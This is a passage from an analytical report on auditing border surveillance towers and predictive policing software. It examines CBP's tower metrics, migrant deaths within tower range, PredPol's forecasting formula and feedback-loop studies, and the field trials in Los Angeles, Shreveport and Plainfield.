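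The condition is still useful because it stops CBP from spending this money on towers it has never tested. But CBP designs the test, runs it and buys the product, so the strength of the safeguard depends on how high CBP sets the pass mark, which outsiders may never see.

The requirement is also limited to the money in that section and to towers on the two land borders, although the law's list of permitted purchases mentions maritime borders separately. The land-border limit could matter a great deal, because officials plan to put 1,497 new towers in coastal and maritime areas, according to GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026). Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, relays MIT Technology Review's broader description of the law as requiring AI on all border towers.

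The contracts should show what suppliers earn money for. GAO lists one with Anduril from 2020 and three from September 2023, whose holders will compete for future orders. The 2023 contracts are for hardware and leave the quantities open. If CBP pays for each tower delivered, a supplier earns the same whether or not its tower leads agents to a dying man. GAO's outline does not include the payment terms, and individual orders could contain penalties for missed detections or breakdowns, so an assessor should ask to see both.

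The 2025 law also limited who could compete. The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril* reports that a CBP spokesperson confirmed Anduril was then the only approved vendor, which shut out its rivals Elbit and General Dynamics until CBP certified their towers. An agency under orders to build can hardly reject its only approved supplier's tower for poor detection, and it will be tempted to set the test at whatever that tower can do. In its later assessment, GAO still expects three vendors to compete, so the monopoly may be temporary.

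### Three tests and no baseline

A DHS programme sets key performance parameters, the requirements its equipment must meet. In November 2021, CBP wrote down three for the towers: detection, availability (how much of the time a tower works) and data transmission. GAO reports that the older towers have met all three and that testing for future deployments has not begun.

These are sensible engineering requirements, but none covers what happens after the data arrive. In an invented example, 1,000 people walk past a tower in a year. The tower is working when 950 of them pass. It detects 855 of those, and the network delivers 846 alerts. The tower could well pass on all three parameters. But if agents reach only 500 of the people who triggered those alerts, half of the 1,000 go unmet, and the tests do not measure that.

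GAO names the parameters but not their thresholds, so it is hard to know what "met" means. In October 2024, an internal memo described about 150 of the remote video system's 500 cameras as out of order, according to Reason, which cites NBC News. Reason adds that the repair contracts are handled by the Federal Aviation Administration, which has different priorities. Most people would not call a system available with nearly a third of its cameras broken. CBP may have run its test before the breakdowns or after the repairs, since officials told GAO that spare parts and new equipment have improved availability since February 2025. Either way, an assessor needs a continuous record of which towers were working on which nights, because a single test result soon goes out of date.

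DHS policy also calls for a baseline, an approved statement of a programme's cost, schedule and performance goals that overseers can later judge it against. The tower programme has not had one since DHS created it in March 2022 by merging four older programmes. CBP officials blamed fluctuating funding and instructions to buy particular towers, and expected approval by January 2026. GAO notes that the programme had not reached the stage at which the policy requires a baseline, but that stage comes very late, since more than 800 towers are already standing. In October 2025 DHS also dissolved the office that oversaw its largest purchases, though officials say at least part of the office has since been restored.

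The planned number of towers keeps changing. One federal description, also on HigherGov, lists about 500, and in 2024 The Intercept reported a plan for more than 1,000. GAO now gives an increase from a "notional 350" to about 2,300 by March 2034. These numbers may not count the same things, since 350 is fewer than the towers already in the field. GAO gives two figures for the existing towers, 803 and 830. The lower one is probably right, because 803 and the 1,497 new towers add up to exactly 2,300, but EFF has repeated the higher one.

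CBP has proposed a simpler baseline, based on the total quantity and the completion date, that would let managers adjust the number, type and placement of towers as needs and budgets change. By its own definition, the programme will be complete when it has 2,300 towers that meet the three parameters. This is the nearest thing to an official objective. Like other proxy measures, the number of towers is easy to check but can distort priorities. Officials told GAO that the deployments are fully funded through fiscal 2028 but that maintaining the towers will take more money than the department now plans to spend. Managers who answer for the number of towers may well fund new ones before repairs.

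### Counting people nobody saw

Border statistics could make up for this if they showed what the towers contribute. Congress requires DHS to report 43 measures of border security each year. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) reviewed those measures and found that the latest report covered 40, of which 19 differed in scope or calculation from the legal definitions. One of the three missing measures is "situational awareness" in each Border Patrol sector, which the law defines as knowledge and understanding of current unlawful crossings. Towers mainly provide that kind of knowledge, but DHS has never reported the measure.

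DHS does report an interdiction rate, which the law calls the unlawful border crossing effectiveness rate:

Effectiveness rate = (A + T) / (A + T + G + U)

Here A is the number of apprehensions, and T is the number of turn-backs, people who enter and promptly return in response to enforcement. G is the number of got-aways, people whom agents saw or found traces of but did not catch. U is the number of people who entered unnoticed, which DHS can only estimate.

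The estimate of how many people slip through unseen, U, can change the rate more than anything agents do. Suppose that in an invented sector A is 60, T is 10, G is 10 and U is 20. The rate is 70 out of 100, or 70%. If U is estimated at 60 instead, the rate drops to 50%, although every recorded number is the same.

The formula can also penalise good surveillance, so an agency that took the rate as its objective would have a reason to look less carefully. If a new tower in this sector spots ten people who would previously have crossed unseen, and no agent is free to stop them, G rises from 10 to 20. The rate should stay at 70%, because U should fall by ten. But if the estimate of U comes from an old model and remains at 20, the rate falls to 64%. If the tower breaks and no got-aways are recorded, the rate rises to 78% with the same estimate of U.

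DHS infers U partly from how people behave after agents catch them. In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, Border Patrol catches 100 people, sends them back and later catches 30 of them again. If all 100 tried again, agents catch about 30% of those who try. If 40 gave up, agents catch half of the 60 who tried. A lower catch rate implies more unseen entries, so the estimate of U depends heavily on how many people give up.

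GAO found that DHS has not assessed the model behind this figure since building it in 2016. The model relies on a survey of migrants' intentions that a Mexican research institute did not conduct in 2021 or 2022 because of the pandemic. For those two years, DHS instead used counts of people agents had seen or detected from traces such as footprints, which is a poor way to estimate how many people escaped notice. DHS statisticians regard the model's results as increasingly problematic because they apply to only a small share of the people who now cross.

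Since 2017, CBP has been developing an alternative, a simulation based on the number, location and capabilities of the sensors at each Border Patrol station. Its advantage is that it doesn't require an assumption about who will try to cross again. But the statisticians thought its estimate of got-aways was too high, and GAO notes that no one can fully validate an estimate of undetected entries against observed data. The simulation could also mislead anyone who used it to judge the towers, because if it takes a tower's capabilities from its specification, it assumes the performance they are trying to check.

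A record of which apprehensions began with a tower's alert would be more useful. But GAO found in 2017 that CBP's data on this were inaccurate and unreliable, and agents told MIT Technology Review that keeping such records remains a low priority, according to Newsroom America. Even good records would omit people who stay home because of a tower and people who take a deadlier route around it. A 2020 RAND Corporation report, quoted by Newsroom America, found that the outcomes that would show success "are not directly observable", and that towers probably have more effect by deterring crossings than by informing agents.

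### Deaths within range

MIT Technology Review and the Times of San Diego approached the question by finding out where people had died. According to Newsroom America's summary of the method, the reporters spent 15 months assembling records of deaths since 2015 from No More Deaths' *US-Mexico Border Death Database* and Humane Borders' data for Arizona. They also requested records from sheriffs in 17 Texas counties, because Texas does not share them online. Fourteen counties sent usable files, totalling more than 4,000 pages. After removing cases with no precise location, the reporters had nearly 4,000 sites where someone had found human remains.

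They started with EFF's map of the towers, which shows about 600 of the roughly 800 in the field, and checked satellite images to estimate when each one was built. Greg Hess, who runs a medical examiner's office in Arizona, advised them on estimating dates of death from descriptions of bodies. They could then check whether a tower was already standing when a person died nearby, and they used terrain maps to estimate whether hills had blocked its view.

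More than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range, about a quarter of all the cases. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death in range. Over 110 people died within range of autonomous towers that Anduril had built since 2021. Most of the deaths were not in blind spots. A separate count around San Diego found at least 138 cases in four years, and more than half of the remains were where a camera should have had a clear view.

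O'Donnell and Guo's main example is José Morales Bernal, whose body was 360 feet from the closest tower. Such a tower can supposedly identify a person at more than twenty times that distance, so distance cannot explain why landfill workers noticed him before Border Patrol did. The tower may have been faulty, it may have classified him wrongly, or an alert may have gone unanswered.

The case of Graciela Gómez Hernández is less clear. She crossed near San Diego on September 14, 2025, and sent her family a last message that afternoon saying she could not go on. Searchers recovered her remains about two weeks later. An Anduril tower 1.4 miles away was just within range, but a hill blocked its view. A General Dynamics tower a mile away had the spot in view, but it was of the older type that had often broken down the year before. Border Patrol did not answer when the reporters asked whether that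 tower was working.

Anduril replied to the reporters that a death near a tower does not prove a missed detection. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, told them that the agency evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. The reporters said neither reply addressed the substance of their questions. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit did not respond.

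### How far the death count can be trusted

MIT Technology Review calls its total an undercount because about 200 towers are missing from the map. That is right for deaths within range of a tower, but the total is more likely too high as a count of deaths that a working tower should have prevented. Towers stand where people cross, some dates of death and installation will be wrong, and a person may have died in range of a tower that had sent an alert.

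The advertised ranges also distort comparisons between types of tower. A circle with a radius of 7.5 miles has 25 times the area of one with a radius of 1.5 miles, so an old video tower could have many more deaths "within range" than an autonomous one on the same hill just because its manufacturer or owner advertised a longer range. Anduril's autonomous towers also had fewer years in which to accumulate cases. Their share of the deaths, only about a tenth, is therefore no evidence that they work better than the older towers.

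The investigation's biggest gap is the lack of a denominator. To calculate an error rate from the deaths, the reporters would need to know how many people walked through each tower's range, how many of them set off an alert and how many were reached by agents. Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts came in around the time of a death, and it usually deletes footage after 30 days unless someone opens an internal review. Some of the bodies lay unnoticed for weeks or months, so footage that could have shown what happened may have been deleted before anyone knew of the death.

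Lillian Perlmutter, who reported the San Diego case, concluded that either the system did not detect these people in distress, or it did and officials did not respond (quoted in Fitzgerald, 2026, *She Died at the San Diego Border*). An auditor with access to the alert logs could often determine within an afternoon which had happened.

### Which part failed

The death count alone does not favour any of the four explanations: a bad goal, a poor measure, poor performance or a poor human response. The other evidence is more specific.

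Border agents have described software that labels groups of people as cattle, which suggests that it performs poorly, but vendors told Axios that it can distinguish people from animals. They could both be right, since software that usually makes the distinction may still fail when people are close together at night. But some errors may result from the choice of threshold, which is how confident the software must be that it has detected people before it sends an alert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups of people and 5,000 cattle pass a tower in a week. With a low threshold, the software flags 19 of the groups and 250 cattle, so about 7% of its alerts are right. With a high threshold, it flags 14 groups and 25 cattle, so about 36% are right. An agency that mainly wants to spare its agents pointless journeys would pick the high threshold and accept missing five more groups each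 week. Even with a better classifier, the agency would still have to choose a threshold.

Broken cameras are also a performance failure, though they result partly from the programme's incentives, because maintenance is underfunded. Agents who say they are too stretched to answer alerts are describing a failure of human response. Records of what towers lead to are unreliable, and this measurement failure makes the other failures harder to see.

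The evidence that the goal itself is at fault is mostly that rescue is missing from the available descriptions of it. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* reports that border authorities say they need surveillance to find people and save them. But rescue does not appear in the statutory definition or among the three parameters, and GAO mentions no such requirement in its outline of the contracts. CBP could answer that towers exist to locate people and that other parts of the agency do the rescuing. It has helicopters whose missions include search and rescue. This division of labour would be reasonable if the towers' alerts reliably started a rescue, but no published measure shows whether they do.

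### What a specification for rescue would measure

If officials want to claim that towers save lives, they could write the claim into the specification. It would need at least these measures:

1. *The share of people detected.* A tower's log cannot contain the people it missed. CBP would have to send staff across the tower's range at times unknown to its operators, in groups and alone, in summer heat and at night, and with cattle nearby. Some of them should lie down, as a casualty would.
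2. *Recognition of distress.* The software, or the agent who sees the picture, would have to distinguish a person who is resting or walking normally from one who has collapsed. The measure is how often they get this right.
3. *Time to reach the person.* The clock should start when someone enters the tower's range and stop when help arrives. The limit should depend on the weather, because a delay that is harmless in March may kill in July.
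4. *Alerts without a response.* Each one needs a recorded reason, such as a false alarm or no agent available.
5. *Working hours.* An average over the year could hide a failure during a heatwave, so the specification should set a separate minimum for dangerous days.
6. *Deaths, inside and outside the range.* Every death in range should trigger a search of the alert log and a hold on deleting footage. Deaths beyond it belong in the count too, in case the tower has only moved them.

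The last of these needs better records than CBP now keeps. GAO has found that many deaths were missing from CBP's tracking system, so the count would have to start from coroners' and sheriffs' files. CBP would also have to keep footage for much longer than 30 days.

All this could be combined into a single rescue rate, the number of people reached alive divided by everyone who was in danger. That rate would have the same flaw as the interdiction rate, because nobody knows how many people died in the desert and were never found. It would also be easy to inflate if agents could record any apprehension in hot weather as a rescue, because the number of rescues would rise without anyone being safer. Inflating it would be harder if someone outside Border Patrol applied a medical definition of distress.

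Rescue would also cost money, because lower thresholds mean more false alarms and more journeys for agents. Legislators might decide that the money would save more lives if spent on water stations or emergency beacons. A written specification would at least let them compare the options.

### Drones that wait for an alert

Border Patrol is considering supplementing the towers with drones that would take off after an alert. According to Rahman, procurement records published on November 6, 2026, set a five-minute limit for the launch and a target of three minutes. The drones could track several people or vehicles at once by day or night, send live video and locations to agents, and return to their docking stations on their own to recharge. CBP is still asking companies what they can offer and may invite some to give demonstrations.

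A drone of this kind could help with rescue by reaching a person long before an agent in a truck and showing on video whether they were walking or lying still. It would also let a short-staffed team rule out false alarms without driving out. But the only performance figure in these plans is the time to launch, which doesn't measure whether anyone gets help. The "items of interest" that the drones would look for include vehicles, contraband and people suspected of crossing illegally, and Rahman's account of the records does not mention people in distress.

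The drone launches only after an alert, so it also depends on the tower's classification. If the software labels a group of people as cattle, no drone takes off. CBP could get around this by sending some flights at random over ground where the towers had reported nobody. It could then use the number of people those flights found to estimate how many its towers miss.

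## Checking whether crime forecasts learn from their own patrols

A border agency could estimate how many people its towers miss by sending drones at random over ground where the towers had reported nobody. A police force that uses crime forecasts needs a similar check. Officers discover some crimes only because a forecast sent them to a street, and the records of those crimes go into the next forecast. Over time, the forecasts may reflect where the police have been more than where crime happens.

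The strength of this effect depends on the formula, who supplies the records and whether officers follow the forecasts at all. The company PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, is the best case to study because its founders published their formula and tested it in the field.

### A formula borrowed from earthquakes

After an earthquake, further shocks are more likely nearby for a while. Burglaries and car thefts also tend to come in clusters, so PredPol's founders adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, divide a police district into boxes 150 metres square and calculate an expected crime rate for each box:

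λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over every crime recorded in the box before time t. The terms are:

- λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t.
- μₙ is the box's background rate, which is high if the box had many crimes over the past year.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the box.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. It has to be below 1, or the chain of crimes would never die out.
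- ω sets how quickly the effect of a crime fades.

Statisticians call such a model self-exciting because each event raises the expected rate of further events. Suppose, with invented values, that a box has a background rate of 0.01 crimes a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary immediately adds θω, or 0.02, to the rate, bringing it to 0.03 crimes a day. A week later, about half of that increase remains. In total, the burglary adds 0.2 expected crimes.

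In this version a crime affects only its own box, so "nearby" means within about a city block. Early each morning the software re-estimated the parameters from the previous 365 days of records, ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map for each patrol shift.

The model's maps changed slowly, even though it can react to yesterday's crimes. In one Los Angeles division, 97% of the boxes were still on the map the next day, and 62% were there a month later. For boxes that a human analyst chose, the figures were 27% and 3%. Officers who followed the software would have returned to mostly the same blocks for weeks, which is one of the conditions for a feedback loop.

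### Crime and recorded crime

The tᵢ in the formula are the times of recorded crimes. Residents called the police about some of these crimes (*reported* crimes), and officers saw others on patrol (*discovered* crimes). Residents can call from anywhere, but officers can only discover crimes where they patrol.

The comparison with earthquakes fails because crime data are collected differently. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), drawing on an article by Haskins, explains that seismographs are everywhere and detect an earthquake wherever it happens, while a police force has a limited number of officers and records more crime where it puts them. An earthquake forecast doesn't change how many earthquakes are recorded, but a crime forecast that directs patrols can increase the crime recorded where they go.

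Leaving out data on race doesn't rule out biased crime forecasts. If the police have recorded a larger share of the crime in one neighbourhood than in another, the times and places in their records reflect that difference. PredPol nevertheless usually answered charges of bias by saying that its algorithm contains no data on race. The Markup (2021) quotes the company as saying this "eliminates the possibility" of certain civil rights violations.

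### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how the loop works with a simple model. One officer patrols either district A or district B each day. An urn contains balls marked A or B, and the share of each represents the software's current estimate of where crime is. Every morning the software draws a ball, puts it back and sends the officer to the district marked on it. If the officer discovers a crime there, the software adds one more ball with the same letter.

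Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 8% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues assume patrols should be proportional to crime, so A should get 10/(10 + 8), or about 56%, of the visits.

Let x be A's share of the balls. On an average day the urn gains 0.10x balls for A and 0.08(1 − x) for B, so A's share of the new balls is:

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.08(1 − x))

If x starts at 50%, A gets 55.6% of the new balls, which happens to be the correct share. But those balls raise x, and when x reaches 55.6%, A gets 61% of the new ones. When x is 90%, A gets 92%. A's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the old ones, so x keeps rising toward 100%. The software counts A's higher crime rate twice, once because each visit to A finds more crime and again because A gets more visits.

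Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn model eventually sends the officer only to the district with the higher crime rate, however small the difference. Their example uses rates of 10% and 11%.

If the two rates are equal, the urn settles at a split that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each kind at the start, every final split is equally likely, so the software could end up sending 80% of patrols to one of two identical districts. Chapman and colleagues found something similar in a 2022 simulation of PredPol's model. They spread invented crimes evenly and at random, sent police to the ten top-ranked areas, and saw hotspots form within 48 simulated days. When they removed the feedback, no hotspots appeared.

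The proof only describes the long run, however, and in this example A's share grows extremely slowly. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each kind and every day brings exactly the average number of discoveries. A's share then takes about 1,170 daily visits, or a little over three years, to rise from 50% to 60%, and more than six million visits to reach 90%. An auditor who knew only the theorem would expect it to rise much faster.

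Real systems can drift faster than this for two reasons. They discard old records, so recent patrols count for more. They also send officers to the top-ranked boxes instead of dividing patrols in proportion, so a box that just misses the list gets no directed patrols.

### Weighting discoveries by where the patrols went

If the software sends 90% of patrols to A, most discoveries will come from A even if the districts are identical, so each discovery there should count for less. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records at random. The software keeps a discovery from A with a probability equal to B's share of the patrols, and a discovery from B with a probability equal to A's share.

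The table works this through for 1,000 days on which A gets 90% of the visits, with the same invented discovery rates.

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes discovered | 90 | 8 |
| Proportion of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 7.2 |

A has 92% of the discoveries but 9 of the 16.2 records kept, or 55.6%. That second share is the same at any value of x. The software keeps records from A at the rate x × 0.10 × (1 − x) and from B at the rate (1 − x) × 0.08 × x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels and leaves a ratio of 10 to 8. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people whom their sampling method was more likely to pick.

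A police force could apply this filter to the records before they reach the forecasting software, so it would not need the vendor's code. The force would need to know how likely each patrol was to go where it went, and which crimes officers had discovered themselves. The filter can't help with a district that is never patrolled, because officers make no discoveries there to reweight. It also assumes that officers look equally hard everywhere. If they search more people per hour in A than in B, the software will treat the extra discoveries in A as extra crime.

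Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they keep coming from B even when the officer is in A. Suppose residents report crimes at the same 10% and 8% rates, and the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight. On an average day A then gains 0.05x + 0.05 balls and B gains 0.04(1 − x) + 0.04. The urn settles where A's share of the new balls equals x:

x = (0.05x + 0.05) / (0.05x + 0.05 + 0.04(1 − x) + 0.04)

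The urn settles at about 58%, only slightly above the correct 56%. If reports have a tenth of the weight, it settles at about 75%. Reports stop the runaway, but A's higher rate still affects the discoveries twice, so some distortion remains until the software filters the discoveries.

The mix of records is therefore the most important thing to find out about a forecasting system. Most burglary records probably start with a victim's call. Drug possession rarely has a victim who would call, so its records depend much more on where officers look.

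Victims' reports can also skew forecasts. Akpinar and colleagues simulated forecasts for Bogotá from these reports alone and found that districts where people report less got fewer predicted hotspots than their crime warranted. The simulation used no crimes discovered by officers, so filtering those out would not have helped.

### The Oakland simulation

The best-known evidence for the loop comes from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). To estimate drug crime without police data, Lum and Isaac combined a statistical replica of Oakland's population with a national health survey on drug use. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but the police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

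Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about the same. To simulate feedback, they increased recorded crime by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The extra crimes widened the gap in predicted crime between targeted places and others.

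Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime, that it used crime reports rather than arrests, and that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum responds in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data did include incidents that led to no arrest. The study used drug crime because it is one of the few offences for which police records can be compared with an independent source. The feedback result does not depend on the estimates of where drug users live.

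These are reasonable answers, but Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase and did not measure whether officers find that much more crime in targeted places. They also chose an offence for which the effect is likely to be large.

Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data in their urn model. In the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, a split in proportion to estimated drug use would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. Using only discovered crimes, the model ended up sending every patrol there, but with the correction it settled near 56.7%. They also ran PredPol's own model for a simulated year, 300 times. Without filtering, its forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right split. With filtered records, the forecasts were still noisy but varied around that split.

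Abandoning the software would not necessarily remove the feedback loop, because traditional hotspot maps use the same records. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's model and two kinds of hotspot map. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in 87.5% of the scenarios and was usually the fairest between neighbourhoods. But its distribution of police across neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in every scenario. The same happened in 75% of scenarios with a map of recent crimes and in 37.5% with a map based on a full year of crimes.

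The direction of the bias also varied. When the Baltimore model used records of aggravated assault, police attention shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, attention shifted mostly towards white ones. An auditor therefore can't assume that Oakland's result holds for another city, or for another offence in the same city.

### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol's founders had stronger evidence than a simulation for their main claim, that the forecasts help officers prevent crime. Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues ran a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day an analyst and the software marked boxes on separate maps, and officers received one of the two at random. The two kinds of map looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew there were two. The trial covered 510 days.

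The software predicted crime better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, the researchers scored each method on days when officers were using the other method's map. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles, the analyst's contained 2.1%, and random boxes would have contained about 1.0%. The analyst was not a very strong baseline, since a simple map of the past week's crimes would have scored 2.9%. A map of crimes from the same year of data the software used would have been a harder test.

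The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues report a 7.4% drop with the software's maps at average patrol levels, or 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, and no statistically significant drop with the analysts' maps. But the difference between the two estimated effects is smaller than its margin of error, and Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the trial was too imprecise to show that the software's maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did.

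Some of the 7.4% may also reflect low crime leading to more patrolling. The figure comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and the random draw did not determine that time. Officers went to the boxes when they had time to spare, and they would have had more of it on days with little crime, when there were fewer calls to answer.

Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and five of the trial's seven authors held stock in the company. This is a good reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the result, though it doesn't invalidate a randomised trial.

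The trial provides little evidence about feedback, because it used property crimes that victims mostly report and officers switched between two sets of maps from day to day. For such crimes, patrols could even lower a box's ranking. If a patrol deters a burglary, the box has one fewer record and may drop in the ranking, although the risk returns when the patrol leaves. Mohler and colleagues suggest that future models should include patrol times.

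### Arrests in the predicted boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to test whether the software led to racially biased arrests. They compared the proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested on software days and on analyst days, and found no significant difference (p = 0.70). Total arrests on software days were about the same as on analyst days in two divisions and slightly lower in the third.

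Inside the boxes, however, officers made roughly twice as many arrests in the software's as in the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the software's boxes, and the figures are consistent with that explanation. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the software's boxes in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analysts'.

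This is useful evidence that replacing these analysts with this software did not change who was arrested, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair. If the analysts' and the software's maps both directed officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, the test would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with, and that they have no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest.

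The two sides disagree less than their main findings suggest. Brantingham and colleagues defend a system that uses reported property crime, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force feeds in arrests or offences that officers have discretion to pursue. Lum and Isaac simulated one such offence. The distinction between reported crime and arrests matters because arrests doubled inside the boxes. If those arrests had gone into the data, the system would have rated the boxes as even more dangerous the next day.

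The Markup examined arrests in 11 police departments that used the commercial product and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day. This could mean that patrols produced no extra arrests, or that officers ignored the predictions, as they did in Plainfield.

### Shreveport, where the maps barely changed

The US Justice Department's research agency funded an independent 2012 trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. The city's analysts built their own statistical model rather than using PredPol. It estimated each block's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month from past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season. Three districts received the forecast maps, and three received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra operations.

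RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts. With only six districts, the trial could have missed a real effect. The districts also did not carry out the plan. The monthly meetings to agree on tactics never took place, and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60% over the trial.

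For the first four months, crime in two of the forecast districts fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their comparison districts. Those two shared a commander, and their officers worked on the project much more intensively than the third district's. The drop did not last once the officers' hours declined. It may have come from the extra effort, the tactics or the maps, and the trial can't separate their effects.

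RAND also suggests that the forecasts may not have added much to ordinary crime maps. Staff soon stopped re-running the model every week because the predicted hotspots hardly moved. A forecast that marks the same blocks as last year's crime map can be accurate without changing where officers patrol.

Shreveport's model also shows how easily patrol data can get into a forecast. Juvenile arrests depend partly on where officers go, and officers in this trial stopped and questioned people in the predicted blocks. The department later added the locations of those interviews to the maps commanders used to choose their next targets, so the people using the model could have created a feedback loop even if the model itself had none.

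### What Plainfield's hit rate can show

A hit rate alone is a poor test of crime forecasts, even one as low as Plainfield's, which was under half a percent. Each prediction covered a box about 500 feet across for one shift, and even in a dangerous place, most shifts pass without a crime in an area that small.

The highest possible hit rate was also very low. The Markup found 336 reports of the predicted crime types over the whole period. If each had matched a different one of the 23,631 predictions, the hit rate would have been 1.4%. The actual maximum was somewhat higher, because shifts overlapped and one crime could match several predictions.

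The Los Angeles trial confirms that software can have a low hit rate and still forecast relatively well. Over the 117 days used for the Southwest result, the software marked 40 boxes a day, or 4,680 in total, and 46 crimes fell inside them. At most about 1% of its predictions were right, but it predicted twice as much crime as the analyst did.

Plainfield looks better when measured by the share of crimes the software predicted. Of the 336 crimes, 34 (10%) happened where and when the software had predicted that type of crime. This is more than double the 4.7% in Los Angeles, but these two figures aren't comparable either, because the share depends on how much of a town the boxes cover. A forecast that marked every block would include every crime but wouldn't help police decide where to patrol.

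The Markup gave the software some leeway by enlarging the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses and excluding boxes that officers had visited, in case a patrol had prevented the crime. It judged that the software did slightly better than random guessing. A test of whether the software was worth buying needs a stronger baseline, because crime is concentrated enough that almost any sensible method beats chance. In Seattle, half of reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5% of the blocks.

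A fair comparison would give every method the same number of boxes, of the same size and for the same shifts and crime types, and then count the crimes that occurred in each method's boxes. The software should beat random boxes, the boxes with the most crime over the past year, and boxes chosen by experienced officers. The comparison with officers matters because, according to the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, officers there thought their own predictions were similar to Geolitica's. The test should also run before officers see the forecasts, so that their patrols don't prevent the crimes or discover extra ones. The Markup has published its data and code, so a researcher could rank Plainfield's blocks by their crimes in the first months of 2018 and see whether the software beat that ranking for the rest of the year.

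A good result in such a test would not rule out a feedback loop, because the records used for scoring may be distorted in the same way as the records used for forecasting. An auditor should therefore ask for three more things:

1. *The origin of each record.* Plainfield's crime reports do not show whether an officer or a resident reported the incident. Without that field nobody can filter the discoveries or even measure how many there are.
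2. *A log of patrols.* Of the 38 jurisdictions in The Markup's first investigation, only Plainfield supplied enough data on patrols for an analysis.
3. *Some patrols at random.* If a force sends a small share of its patrols to randomly chosen boxes, the crimes they discover give an estimate that does not depend on the forecast. This costs some officer time, and the force would have to make sure that random patrols did not become a pretext for random stops.

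### After Geolitica

When Geolitica, formerly PredPol, wound down in 2023, its engineers and customers went to SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, which sells the patrol-management product ResourceRouter. The Markup reported that SoundThinking did not buy Geolitica's forecasting code. SoundThinking had already bought another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Studies of PredPol's formula therefore reveal little about how accurate its former customers' current software is, and those customers need new tests.

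It has also become harder to tell which forces use forecasts, because vendors now sell them as one feature of a larger package. Geolitica offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance, and the department bought the cheapest. So a contract alone may not show whether a force uses forecasts. According to Semsar and colleagues, Baltimore's police do use them, and adopted the tools without first evaluating how they would behave there over time. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, concluded in a 2026 review that predictive policing holds promise, but only if agencies confirm that their tools work.

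British police have also used forecasts. Mohler and colleagues ran a second accuracy test in Kent, where the software again beat the local analyst. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists a knife crime model at West Midlands Police as a deployed example, and warns that arrests are a poor proxy for offending. Feedback is hard to check for with knife crime, because a stabbing usually comes to light through a victim or a hospital, while police find many carried knives by searching people. A model that counts both as "knife crime" would mix incidents reported to police with offences police found through their own searches.

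IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes a new UK national hub with a broader purpose, meant to speed up investigations and automate administrative work. This could free 3,000 officers for frontline duties. If forecasts direct some of those officers, the extra patrols will discover more crime, which strengthens the case for recording the source of each crime report.

The civil liberties group Liberty is campaigning for legal limits on police AI, including tools that predict where and when crime will occur. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for independent testing before any system is used on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards and a traceable record of how each decision was reached. Testing before deployment would reveal an inaccurate model but not a feedback loop, which starts only once officers act on the forecasts. Detecting the loop would require monitoring that covers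 the patrol logs as well as the software's own records.

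## Checking what a risk score about a person measures

Some police and border systems score people instead of places. A wrong score can do more harm than a wrong forecast about a street, which wastes a patrol, because the score can stay with a person from one arrest to the next without the person ever learning of it. Checking such a score takes three steps.

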